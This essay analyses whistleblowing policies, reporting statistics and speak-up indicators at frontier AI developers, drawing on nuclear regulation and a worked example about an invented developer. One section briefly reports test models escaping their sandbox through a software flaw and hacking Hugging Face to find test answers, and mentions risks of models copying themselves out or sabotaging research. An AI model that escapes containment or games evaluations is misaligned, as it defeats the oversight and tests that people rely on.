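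The separate route makes sense because experts can honestly disagree about whether a test is strong enough, and an investigator can't settle that by collecting documents and interviewing witnesses. But the review mainly examines who made the decision and how well informed they were. Managers at Davis-Besse knew about the leaks and put off dealing with them. A review of that decision could have found that the right managers had made it with plenty of information, while acid continued to corrode the reactor lid.

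Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies, described its limits in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Other kinds of misconduct fell under unpublished policies.

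Anthropic staff can report concerns anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, the company whose data Stubben and Welch analysed. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was the co-founder Jared Kaplan, and any about him go to Anthropic's president. A complaint about the leadership as a whole would still go to one of its members. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff also have an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

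Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less, but all three have described their arrangements to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The table combines what the companies have published with their marks out of ten in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected until 3 June.

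| Company | What outsiders can read | Anonymous reporting | Going to the authorities | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy on misconduct and AI safety | Yes, with anonymous replies | Allowed without telling the company | Misconduct: update within 30 days. AI safety: notice when the review ends |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Yes, with anonymous replies | Full marks for explaining the right | No deadline disclosed |
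| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | No marks for two-way anonymous contact | Full marks for explaining the right | Two marks for feedback within three months |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned, in a new procedure for AI risks | Eight marks | No deadline disclosed |
| xAI | A brief statement | No marks for two-way anonymous contact | Staff may tell agencies about "imminent threats to public safety" | No deadline disclosed |

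xAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that its unpublished policy applies only to its own employees, so it does not protect contractors. The 2026 index reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. If that's right, SB 53 may cover very few people at the company, which would naturally lead to few reports.

### How far to trust the scores

The Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy on 29 items, such as whether it protects people who investigate reports. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) used a similar scale, so readers can compare the two editions.

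| Average score out of 10 | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Meta's score more than doubled, but this might not mean that its staff are better off. A company gets zero for any item it discloses nothing about. Meta isn't among the companies whose answers appear in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), but it did answer the survey for the 2026 edition. Some of the rise could therefore come from Meta telling the graders about policies it already had. The same rule helps Google, which scores higher than OpenAI even though outsiders can read OpenAI's policy but not most of Google's.

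Individual marks are also open to dispute. OpenAI got zero for two-way anonymous contact, although its policy provides it. It got full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists a separate process for such cases as missing from the policy. OpenAI's unpublished survey answers may explain the full marks. Changing either mark would move OpenAI's average by about a quarter of a point, which is most of the gap between it and Anthropic. The scores are precise enough to separate xAI from the other four developers, but not to rank the top three.

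AIWI found that the new OpenAI policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found that it doesn't commit to monthly updates for the person who reported a concern or to quarterly briefings for officers and directors, though OpenAI may do both in practice. The policy does let everyone use the anonymous channel for these concerns, not only covered employees.

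The scores also show how much of the 2024 letter the companies have adopted. In July 2024, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. According to the 2026 index, Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined its reasonable marks for policy. No company scored any marks for independent certification of its reporting system, which would be one way to make an anonymous process verifiable. For protecting people who go to the media as a last resort, Google scored ten, OpenAI five, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI zero. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

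Even a good policy may not protect employees much. AIWI points out that in the US an internal policy doesn't normally create rights an employee can enforce. It also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In about 75 percent of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the insider had reported internally first, and such people made up 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, and an employer can't punish a complaint it hasn't heard about, so the effect of reporting internally on the risk of retaliation is unknown. Still, an employee who knows these figures has a reason to avoid even a well-designed company hotline.

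### No counts and no surveys

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't publish how many concerns their staff raise internally, what the concerns are about or how they end. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored all nine companies zero for tracking outcomes, delays, retaliation and the share of anonymous reports. Some companies may track these privately.

Companies in other industries publish such figures. The index names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their internal systems, including through annual statistics. A small AI company could object, as the NRC does for small licensees, that a count might identify who had complained, but a company-wide total would reveal very little at companies as large as Google and Meta.

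Anthropic has come closest to publishing regular figures on how much staff use its reporting system. In its policy, it promised to monitor compliance and to use both internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among the leading AI developers. According to AIWI, Anthropic also informally shared information on the system's use with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during a review.

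None of the five companies appears to have published a staff survey about raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for a company to have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 percent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible retaliation case in the past two years. The NRC's own staff, at 68 percent in 2015, would have fallen just short of 70 percent, though their question covered every kind of concern and was probably harder to agree with.

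AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. If so, a low number of reported concerns at an AI developer could simply mean that few employees have heard of its hotline.

### A letter that the chief executive signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

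*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories at launch, which had reached 1,171 by the next day and kept rising. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists some of the senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer; and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

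The companies reacted differently than OpenAI had in 2024. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

A letter like this could show that staff are free to speak or that their internal channels have failed. The Right to Warn letter was partly evidence of failure, because its signatories complained about the channels themselves and the OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. The 2026 signatories did not complain about their employers. They worried that competition puts pressure on each company not to slow down alone. An internal hotline can't fix that, so a company with excellent channels could have produced just as many signatures.

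The letter isn't strong evidence of freedom to speak either. A researcher at Anthropic who signs the same statement as her chief executive takes little risk. Signatures from Google and Meta staff would be stronger evidence, since neither company publicly backed the letter, but senior people at both had also signed. Some signatories voiced doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, and signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. He was disagreeing with parts of the letter, though, not with Google.

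The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered the letter proof that many employees expect research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. He also praised its wording because people could sign it without believing that anyone needed to act yet or holding any particular view of the dangers. The second point weakens the first, because the easier a letter is to sign, the less each signature shows about how worried the signer is.

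### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported.

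A researcher leaving Anthropic over fears of "uncontrollable" AI explained his views in seven posts, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly. He also said that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. The translation contains no claim that Anthropic ignored a report or punished anyone. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could build AI beyond human ability responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

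The replies from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence of freedom to speak than the July letter. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In the same reply, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10 percent and said Anthropic was doing its best but wasn't on track to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

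It is hard to imagine the operations director of a nuclear plant saying publicly that the plant had no plan for its worst accident, and the chief executive mostly agreeing. But Hubinger holds a senior post that would be difficult to fill, so his candour doesn't show that a contractor or a new engineer would feel equally safe speaking up. Similarly, interviews in other departments at Saint Lucie didn't reveal what the operators thought.

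The replies also show why freedom to speak isn't the same as a good safety culture. If Coxon is right, people at Anthropic can say what worries them, but competition still determines how fast the company moves. A survey that asked only whether staff felt able to raise concerns could give Anthropic a high score and miss his complaint.

The number of resignations is a poor indicator of safety problems at AI developers. Reporter.gr calls Coxon one of the first people to leave Anthropic over AI safety, and mentions a safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. Two departures in a year are too few to show a trend, and outsiders hear only about the people who explain themselves publicly. Publicity varies even more, and it doesn't measure how serious a company's problems are. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carried an Associated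 Press report that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. Three days later paddo put the views at 169 million, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI.

Resignations can also improve the company's other figures. Suppose 65 of a company's 100 safety staff say they can raise concerns without fear, which is below the Future of Life Institute's mark of 70 percent. If 10 of the other 35 resign, the share rises to 65 of 90, or 72 percent, and the company meets the mark.

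### Did anyone warn before the security incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one were attempting a test of hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. It is not clear from this account whether any employee had warned beforehand that the test environment was weak.

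People at OpenAI had recognised the general danger before the incident. In its answers for the 2026 index, the company wrote that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and that it needed to improve its internal controls before more capable systems arrived. It also said that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after staff were already using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use. OpenAI's answers were a company's statements to an outside assessor, and they don't show whether anyone below senior level had raised the problem or how managers had responded.

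Anthropic's models also had incidents during security tests, and the company later raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the increase to "recent incident disclosures" and added that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating of "very low". The rating rose after the incidents, so it was a lagging indicator, and it doesn't show whether staff concerns had been rising earlier.

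Anthropic also gave one of its models access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review the risk report. A human or AI reviewer with that access could look for earlier warnings from staff, although employees might write less freely if they knew their messages could be searched. NRC inspectors do something similar when they follow up a problem by going through 18 months of allegations and internal reports. A reviewer at an AI developer would also have to count the warnings about failures that never happened, because in a company where hundreds of people work on safety, someone has probably predicted almost every kind of accident.

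## Which of these measures could work as indicators for AI developers?

A few organisations have suggested figures that AI developers could track but don't yet publish. The most detailed list is in AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and then evidence that the policies work. The evidence would include the number of reports, the share made anonymously over time, the outcomes, retaliation complaints, the percentage of reporters who later left, how often people appeal, and surveys on whether staff know and trust the system.

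The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists seven indicators, including the two on surveys and internal channels. Others include giving risk assessors enough independence and reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers based mainly on the EU code, also has a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) supports such measures on the grounds that people several levels below senior management see risks first, and at AI developers they may come across new ones by accident.

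AIWI and the EU code name things to measure but set no thresholds. The table covers eight candidates.

| Measure | Who holds the figures | A rise could mean | A fall could mean | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reports in a period per 1,000 staff | The company | More problems, or more trust | Fewer problems, fear, or staff who don't know the channel | Log trivial items, or steer people to private chats |
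| External share: reports to authorities divided by all reports | Authorities and the company, each with half | Less trust in the company, or better knowledge of outside channels | Better internal channels, or fear of going outside | Pad the internal count |
| Anonymous share of reports | The company | Fear, or a new web form | Trust, or doubt that the channel is really anonymous | Make it harder to leave the name blank |
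| Median days from report to resolution | The company | A backlog, or harder cases | Faster repairs, or hasty closures | Close cases before fixing anything |
| Substantiated reports divided by closed reports | The company | Better evidence, or only very sure people reporting | Vaguer reports, or lenient investigators | Choose the standard of proof |
| Retaliation complaints that an investigator, agency or court upholds | The company, agencies and courts | More retaliation, or fairer investigations | Less retaliation, or more settlements | Settle privately |
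| Share of staff who say they would raise a concern, with the response rate | Whoever runs the survey | More trust, or unhappy staff not answering | Less trust, or franker answers | Choose flattering questions |
| Yearly departures from safety teams divided by average team size | The company | Distrust, or better offers elsewhere | Contentment, or shares that staff would lose by leaving | Redefine the team |

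### Counting internal reports

Nobody knows how many safety reports to expect from a healthy AI developer. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations, which received a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. Australia's company regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies and found a median of 0.22 per 100. A developer with 3,000 staff would get about 50 reports a year at the NAVEX rate and about 7 at the ASIC rate.

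ASIC warns against comparing its figures directly with NAVEX's, because definitions differ and NAVEX's data come only from organisations that use its services. Both sets of figures also include every kind of complaint. In 68 percent of the Australian companies, the most common subject was a workplace dispute, grievance or mistreatment. A developer would need to count AI safety concerns separately. OpenAI could already do this because its policy lists them as a separate category.

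A company can also change its rate without changing how staff feel. Among Australian companies with at least 5,000 employees, those with a dedicated web page for reports had a median rate of 0.45 per 100, compared with 0.25 for those without one. OpenAI's policy asks staff to raise concerns through "normal, good-faith dialogue" whenever possible, so a concern that a manager settles in conversation may never be counted. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing a company with its own past, and only while its reporting channels and definitions stay the same.

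A very low count is also worth investigating. Thirty of the Australian companies had received no reports in a year, and six of those had more than 2,500 employees. At the median rate, a company with 2,500 employees would average 5.5 reports a year and receive none in only 0.4 percent of years, so chance is unlikely to explain all six zeros. ASIC says that managers may have settled problems before anyone needed the channel, but it advises companies with few reports to check whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

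### Who uses which channel

The external share distinguished between some of the invented sites, but a real regulator might learn more by comparing the concerns people raise inside the company with those they raise outside it. In 2024 the NRC received many more discrimination concerns than usual from Saint Lucie, while the plant's employee concerns program received none. At Quad Cities, the NRC and the company's program both noticed a trend in concerns about the health physics department, which handles radiation protection. Inspectors found a chilled work environment in one department at Saint Lucie and an adequate climate for raising concerns at Quad Cities.

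Two plants are enough to illustrate the idea but not to test it. Still, the overall share of reports made externally can hide differences between subjects. Suppose a developer's staff make 40 internal reports about weak tests and three external reports about retaliation. Only 7 percent of the reports are external, but all the retaliation reports are. SB 53 won't bring the internal and external reports together. It would be safer for companies to give the state their internal counts by subject than for the state to give companies its counts, which managers could use to work out who had complained.

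The share of allegations made anonymously was a poor measure of fear at these two plants, even though it looks like a direct one. Only 4 percent of Saint Lucie's onsite allegations in 2024 were anonymous, although most of its operators wouldn't take safety concerns up their chain of command. At Quad Cities, the share was one in 11.

The share of reports that are anonymous also depends on how people report. NAVEX finds that people who report through a website are more likely to withhold their names than people who report in other ways. Safecall (2026), another company that runs reporting lines, says 71 percent of its reports come through the web and 56 percent of its cases are anonymous. Developers that open new anonymous channels to comply with SB 53 will probably get more anonymous reports, even if their staff trust them as much as before. A better sign of trust might be how often anonymous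 reporters come back to answer follow-up questions, which NAVEX also tracks.

### What happens to reports

The median time to close a case can rise while long delays become less common. Between 2024 and 2025, the median for NAVEX's customers rose from 21 to 28 days, but the share of cases that stayed open for more than 100 days fell. Long delays matter more than the median when hazards are serious. A median of closed cases also leaves out cases that are still open. If a company closes three reports in 10, 12 and 15 days and leaves two unresolved for 300 days, its median is 12 days.

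The number of safety reports open for more than 90 days and the age of the oldest would be useful indicators for a regulator. The leaks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would have been among the unresolved issues. Recording appeals and asking people who file reports whether they are satisfied, as AIWI proposes, would help catch reports that were closed too hastily.

Substantiation rates are harder to use. The median NAVEX customer substantiated 44 percent of reports, the Australian companies averaged 24 percent, and the NRC's five-year average for reactors is 22 percent. These organisations apply different standards to different kinds of complaint, so the differences don't show whose staff are more often right.

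Another problem for AI developers is that there are few agreed rules to check a concern against. The Right to Warn letter, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes, said that many of the risks "are not yet regulated". An investigator can establish that a company skipped a promised test, but has no agreed standard for judging whether a test was too weak. The company also judges concerns about its own conduct. Before OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute.

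Upheld retaliation complaints are too rare to show a trend. In the Australian data, about 3 percent of reports that qualified for legal protection alleged mistreatment of a whistleblower, and NAVEX's customers substantiated 16 percent of retaliation reports. If both rates applied to a developer with 50 reports a year, it would uphold a retaliation complaint about once every four years (50 × 0.03 × 0.16 = 0.24 a year). One upheld complaint is enough reason to talk to the complainant's colleagues, but years without one are very weak evidence that retaliation isn't happening.

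Much retaliation would also be hard to prove. One insider told AIWI that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. *Call on AI companies*, a post about the same campaign, gives the example of a company that moves the person who complained to another team and leaves those responsible in place. AIWI's suggestion of tracking how many reporters later leave could detect some of this, though a company can't track anonymous reporters.

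### Asking staff, and watching who leaves

A survey avoids the shortage of reports because people with nothing to report can answer it too. If 300 people answer each time and about 80 percent agree with a statement, a seven-point fall in agreement between two surveys is more than chance would normally produce. A developer that receives two or three external reports a year can't measure change that precisely by counting them.

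The wording of survey questions matters a lot, though. In the staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS), one of the largest such surveys in the world, the share of staff who would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice has stayed just above 70 percent for five years, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reports that only 49.8 percent were confident their organisation would address their concerns. A hospital could quote either figure as its score for speaking up. A developer should ask both questions, since people can feel safe raising concerns and still expect nothing to happen.

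The response rate matters as much. *We are not getting safer* (2024) reports that 707,460 of 1.4 million NHS staff, about half, answered the survey in 2023. If 70 percent of those who answered felt secure, the share for the whole workforce could be anywhere from 35 percent, if none of the others felt secure, to 85 percent, if all of them did. The true share is probably much nearer the middle of that range, but people who distrust their employer may well be the least likely to answer.

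A staff survey can also fail to show whether employees are afraid to speak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI half marks for risk culture and noted that only its framework mentioned surveying employees. But the survey xAI describes asks for predictions about AI progress, such as future benchmark results.

Departures from safety teams are easier to count but harder to interpret. Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff, of whom a tenth normally leave each year. If people decide independently, eight or more will leave by chance in about 4 percent of years. If the usual rate rises to a fifth, eight or more will leave in 56 percent of years. So the measure can detect a large change, but higher pay at a rival could also cause one. Comparing departures with those from the company's other research teams and holding independent exit interviews would help identify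 the cause.

The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) covers public departures and disputes at eight companies. It found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai. This could be because staff were content or because they were afraid to speak. Google's newest case came from a former cloud-computing director who said his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported misconduct that included being drunk at work. The case may be evidence of how Google treats complaints, but it says very little about AI safety.

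### What nuclear power has that AI lacks

The NRC can compare about 55 operating sites, so the median barely changes when one site has a terrible year. With five developers, the median is the third-ranked company's count. Suppose the five have 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 external reports, and a company gets a closer look if its count exceeds three times the median. The company with 10 is over the limit of 6. If the three companies in the middle each receive two more reports the next year, the median rises to 4 and the limit to 12, so a company that still has 10 is now under the limit.

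Comparing each developer with its own past avoids this, but takes a few years of figures that use the same definitions.

Fast growth distorts these comparisons. Stubben and Welch wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that companies with fewer employees tended to use their reporting systems more per person, so a developer's reporting rate could fall simply because it was hiring. New employees may also not know that the channel exists.

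The NRC also has staff who can investigate the reasons behind a number. Its routine program involves thousands of inspection hours for each reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the agency could send a qualified assessor to Saint Lucie. SB 53 gives no California agency such inspectors. For now, the most realistic way to investigate an odd figure in the US is for the developer's board to hire an outside assessor. In the EU, developers that sign the code commit to documenting how they assess and reduce risk and to giving that documentation on request to the AI Office, which oversees these models. The office could reasonably ask for survey results as part of that documentation.

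Developers' internal counts could be much larger than the NRC's usual two or three allegations per site, which would give them an advantage over nuclear plants.

### Two reports a year

Take a developer whose staff send an average of two reports a year to the authorities, independently of each other. The regulator decides to look more closely if it receives five or more. By the Poisson formula, the chance of a false alarm is

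*1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 0.053*

or about 5 percent a year. Now suppose that something goes wrong and the average doubles to four. The chance of five or more reports is then 37 percent, so the regulator will probably miss the change in the first year. It would miss it two years running 40 percent of the time.

A lower alarm level catches more real changes but also gives more false alarms. Larger numbers of reports improve both.

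| Usual reports a year | Alarm at | False alarms, per year | Chance of catching a doubling, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 2 | 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 2 | 6 or more | 2% | 21% |
| 20 | 28 or more | 5% | 98% |

If a regulator watched five developers that each averaged two reports a year, and set an alarm at five reports from any one of them, it would have at least one false alarm in about 24 percent of years. Counting reports over two years helps a little. With an alarm at eight reports, the false-alarm rate for each developer is still 5 percent and the chance of detecting a doubling rises to 55 percent, but the regulator has to wait two years for the result. False alarms are more common than calculated here if one incident prompts several people to report.

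Small numbers make it even harder to tell when people have stopped reporting concerns. If fear halves the average from two reports a year to one, the regulator receives none in 37 percent of years, but it would have received none in 14 percent of years anyway. A company that usually receives 20 reports a year can set an alarm at 12 or fewer, which would give a false alarm in 4 percent of years and catch a halving 79 percent of the time. Internal counts are larger, so they are better for detecting this kind of silence.

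### One developer over four quarters

Calder is an invented AI developer. Last year its staff made an average of four internal safety reports per 1,000 people each quarter, and sent two to the authorities in the whole year. Its board hires an outside firm to monitor the figures, and the authorities agree to give the firm their total in confidence, which no law now requires. Before the year begins, the board and the firm agree on three warning signs:

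- internal reports are so low that chance would produce such a count less than 5 percent of the time at last year's rate;
- at least three reports go outside, and they make up at least a quarter of all reports;
- the share of all staff who answer the quarterly survey and say they would raise a serious safety concern is at least 15 points below the first quarter.

If one sign appears, the firm asks Calder for a written explanation. If two or more appear in the same quarter, it interviews staff.

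| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Internal safety reports | 12 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Internal reports per 1,000 staff | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| External reports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| External share | 0% | 7% | 10% | 33% |
| Survey response rate | 75% | 73% | 60% | 48% |
| Respondents who would raise a concern | 84% | 84% | 86% | 85% |
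| All staff who answered and said they would | 63% | 61% | 52% | 41% |

In the second quarter, last year's rate predicts 14 internal reports and Calder gets 13, which isn't unusual. In the third quarter, it predicts 16 and Calder gets nine. Chance would produce nine or fewer 4.3 percent of the time, so the first sign appears and the firm writes to the company. Managers reply that they have hired 1,000 people since the first quarter and that the new staff haven't learned about the channel yet.

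The firm can check whether growth is a plausible explanation. If the new staff sent no reports, the original 3,000 people would be expected to send 12, and there would be a 24 percent chance of nine or fewer. Growth could easily be the reason, so the firm accepts the explanation but asks Calder to tell new staff about the channel.

By the fourth quarter the explanation no longer fits well. At last year's rate, Calder would get 18 internal reports, but it gets six. A count that low would occur by chance about once in a thousand quarters, and less than 5 percent of the time even if no new employee reported anything. Three reports have gone outside the firm, compared with an average of one every six months last year, and the survey share has fallen 22 points. All three signs have now appeared, so the firm starts interviewing.

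The share of respondents who said they would raise a concern, which is the result managers would probably quote, stayed near 85 percent all year. That is well above the Future of Life Institute's mark of 70 percent, though that mark is for a slightly different question. The warning sign was that some people stopped answering, but they may only have been tired of surveys, since Calder sent four in a year.

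Requiring two signs reduces false alarms. If each of three signs appeared falsely in 5 percent of quarters and they were independent, at least one would appear in 14 percent of quarters, but two or more in only 0.7 percent. But a reorganisation could reduce reports and survey responses at the same time, so the signs aren't really independent and the true rate of false alarms would be higher.

The interviewers pick people at random from the organisational chart and ask, as NRC inspectors do, whether they know of anyone who hesitated to raise a concern. They might learn that a manager moved a researcher off her project in July after she criticised a safety test, and that her colleagues concluded that raising concerns was risky. Or they might learn that engineers started recording safety problems in their ordinary bug tracker in July, and that all three external reports came from two people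 who disagreed with one decision. Both explanations fit every number in the table. If the second is true, Calder has done nothing wrong, and a regulator that had fined it based on the figures would have made a serious mistake.

### Objections

Companies may respond to such indicators by discouraging reports, as nuclear companies might have done if the NRC had turned its 1997 warning signs into fixed thresholds. They have less reason to do this if a high count leads only to questions, and even less if a low count does too, because a manager who suppresses reports would then face questions as well. ASIC's approach is similar. It plans to write to companies whose practices fell well short, point out the gaps and encourage them to improve. It also wants companies to compare their own figures with those of similar firms.

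Managers would still prefer to avoid interviews, so they would still have a motive to distort the figures. Indicators that lead only to questions are also easy to ignore, and the NRC ignored allegations about Millstone for years. Without penalizing companies for the numbers themselves, the rule could require an inquiry within a fixed period once the signs appear, and the law could punish companies that falsify figures or retaliate against people who report concerns.

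The risk that figures could identify reporters is harder to deal with. One former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone had attended training on the company's whistleblowing process, so even attendance figures could expose people. A developer could report exact figures to a regulator in confidence and publish only yearly totals, or ranges such as "fewer than five". With that range, the public couldn't see a rise from two reports to four. This loss of detail seems acceptable for small companies. Large ones have less reason to withhold figures, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

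Staff might also use the channel to campaign. If 200 people at Calder filed the same objection to a military contract, the internal rate would jump from 1.3 to more than 45 per 1,000 staff and hide a lack of reports about anything else. The firm could record the number of people who report and the number of separate matters they raise, and apply its rule to the second number. A company could then lower the count by merging ten different complaints about one test into a single matter, so an outside reviewer would have to check a sample. A campaign would also be informative, because people rarely organise through a channel they are afraid to use.

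Good figures can do harm if they lead a board or regulator to stop looking. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had excellent ratings while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Boards and regulators should therefore use indicators to add inquiries but never to cancel them, and should interview some staff every year whatever the figures are. The interviews would also show how often staff are afraid to speak at developers whose figures look normal. There is no evidence on this yet.
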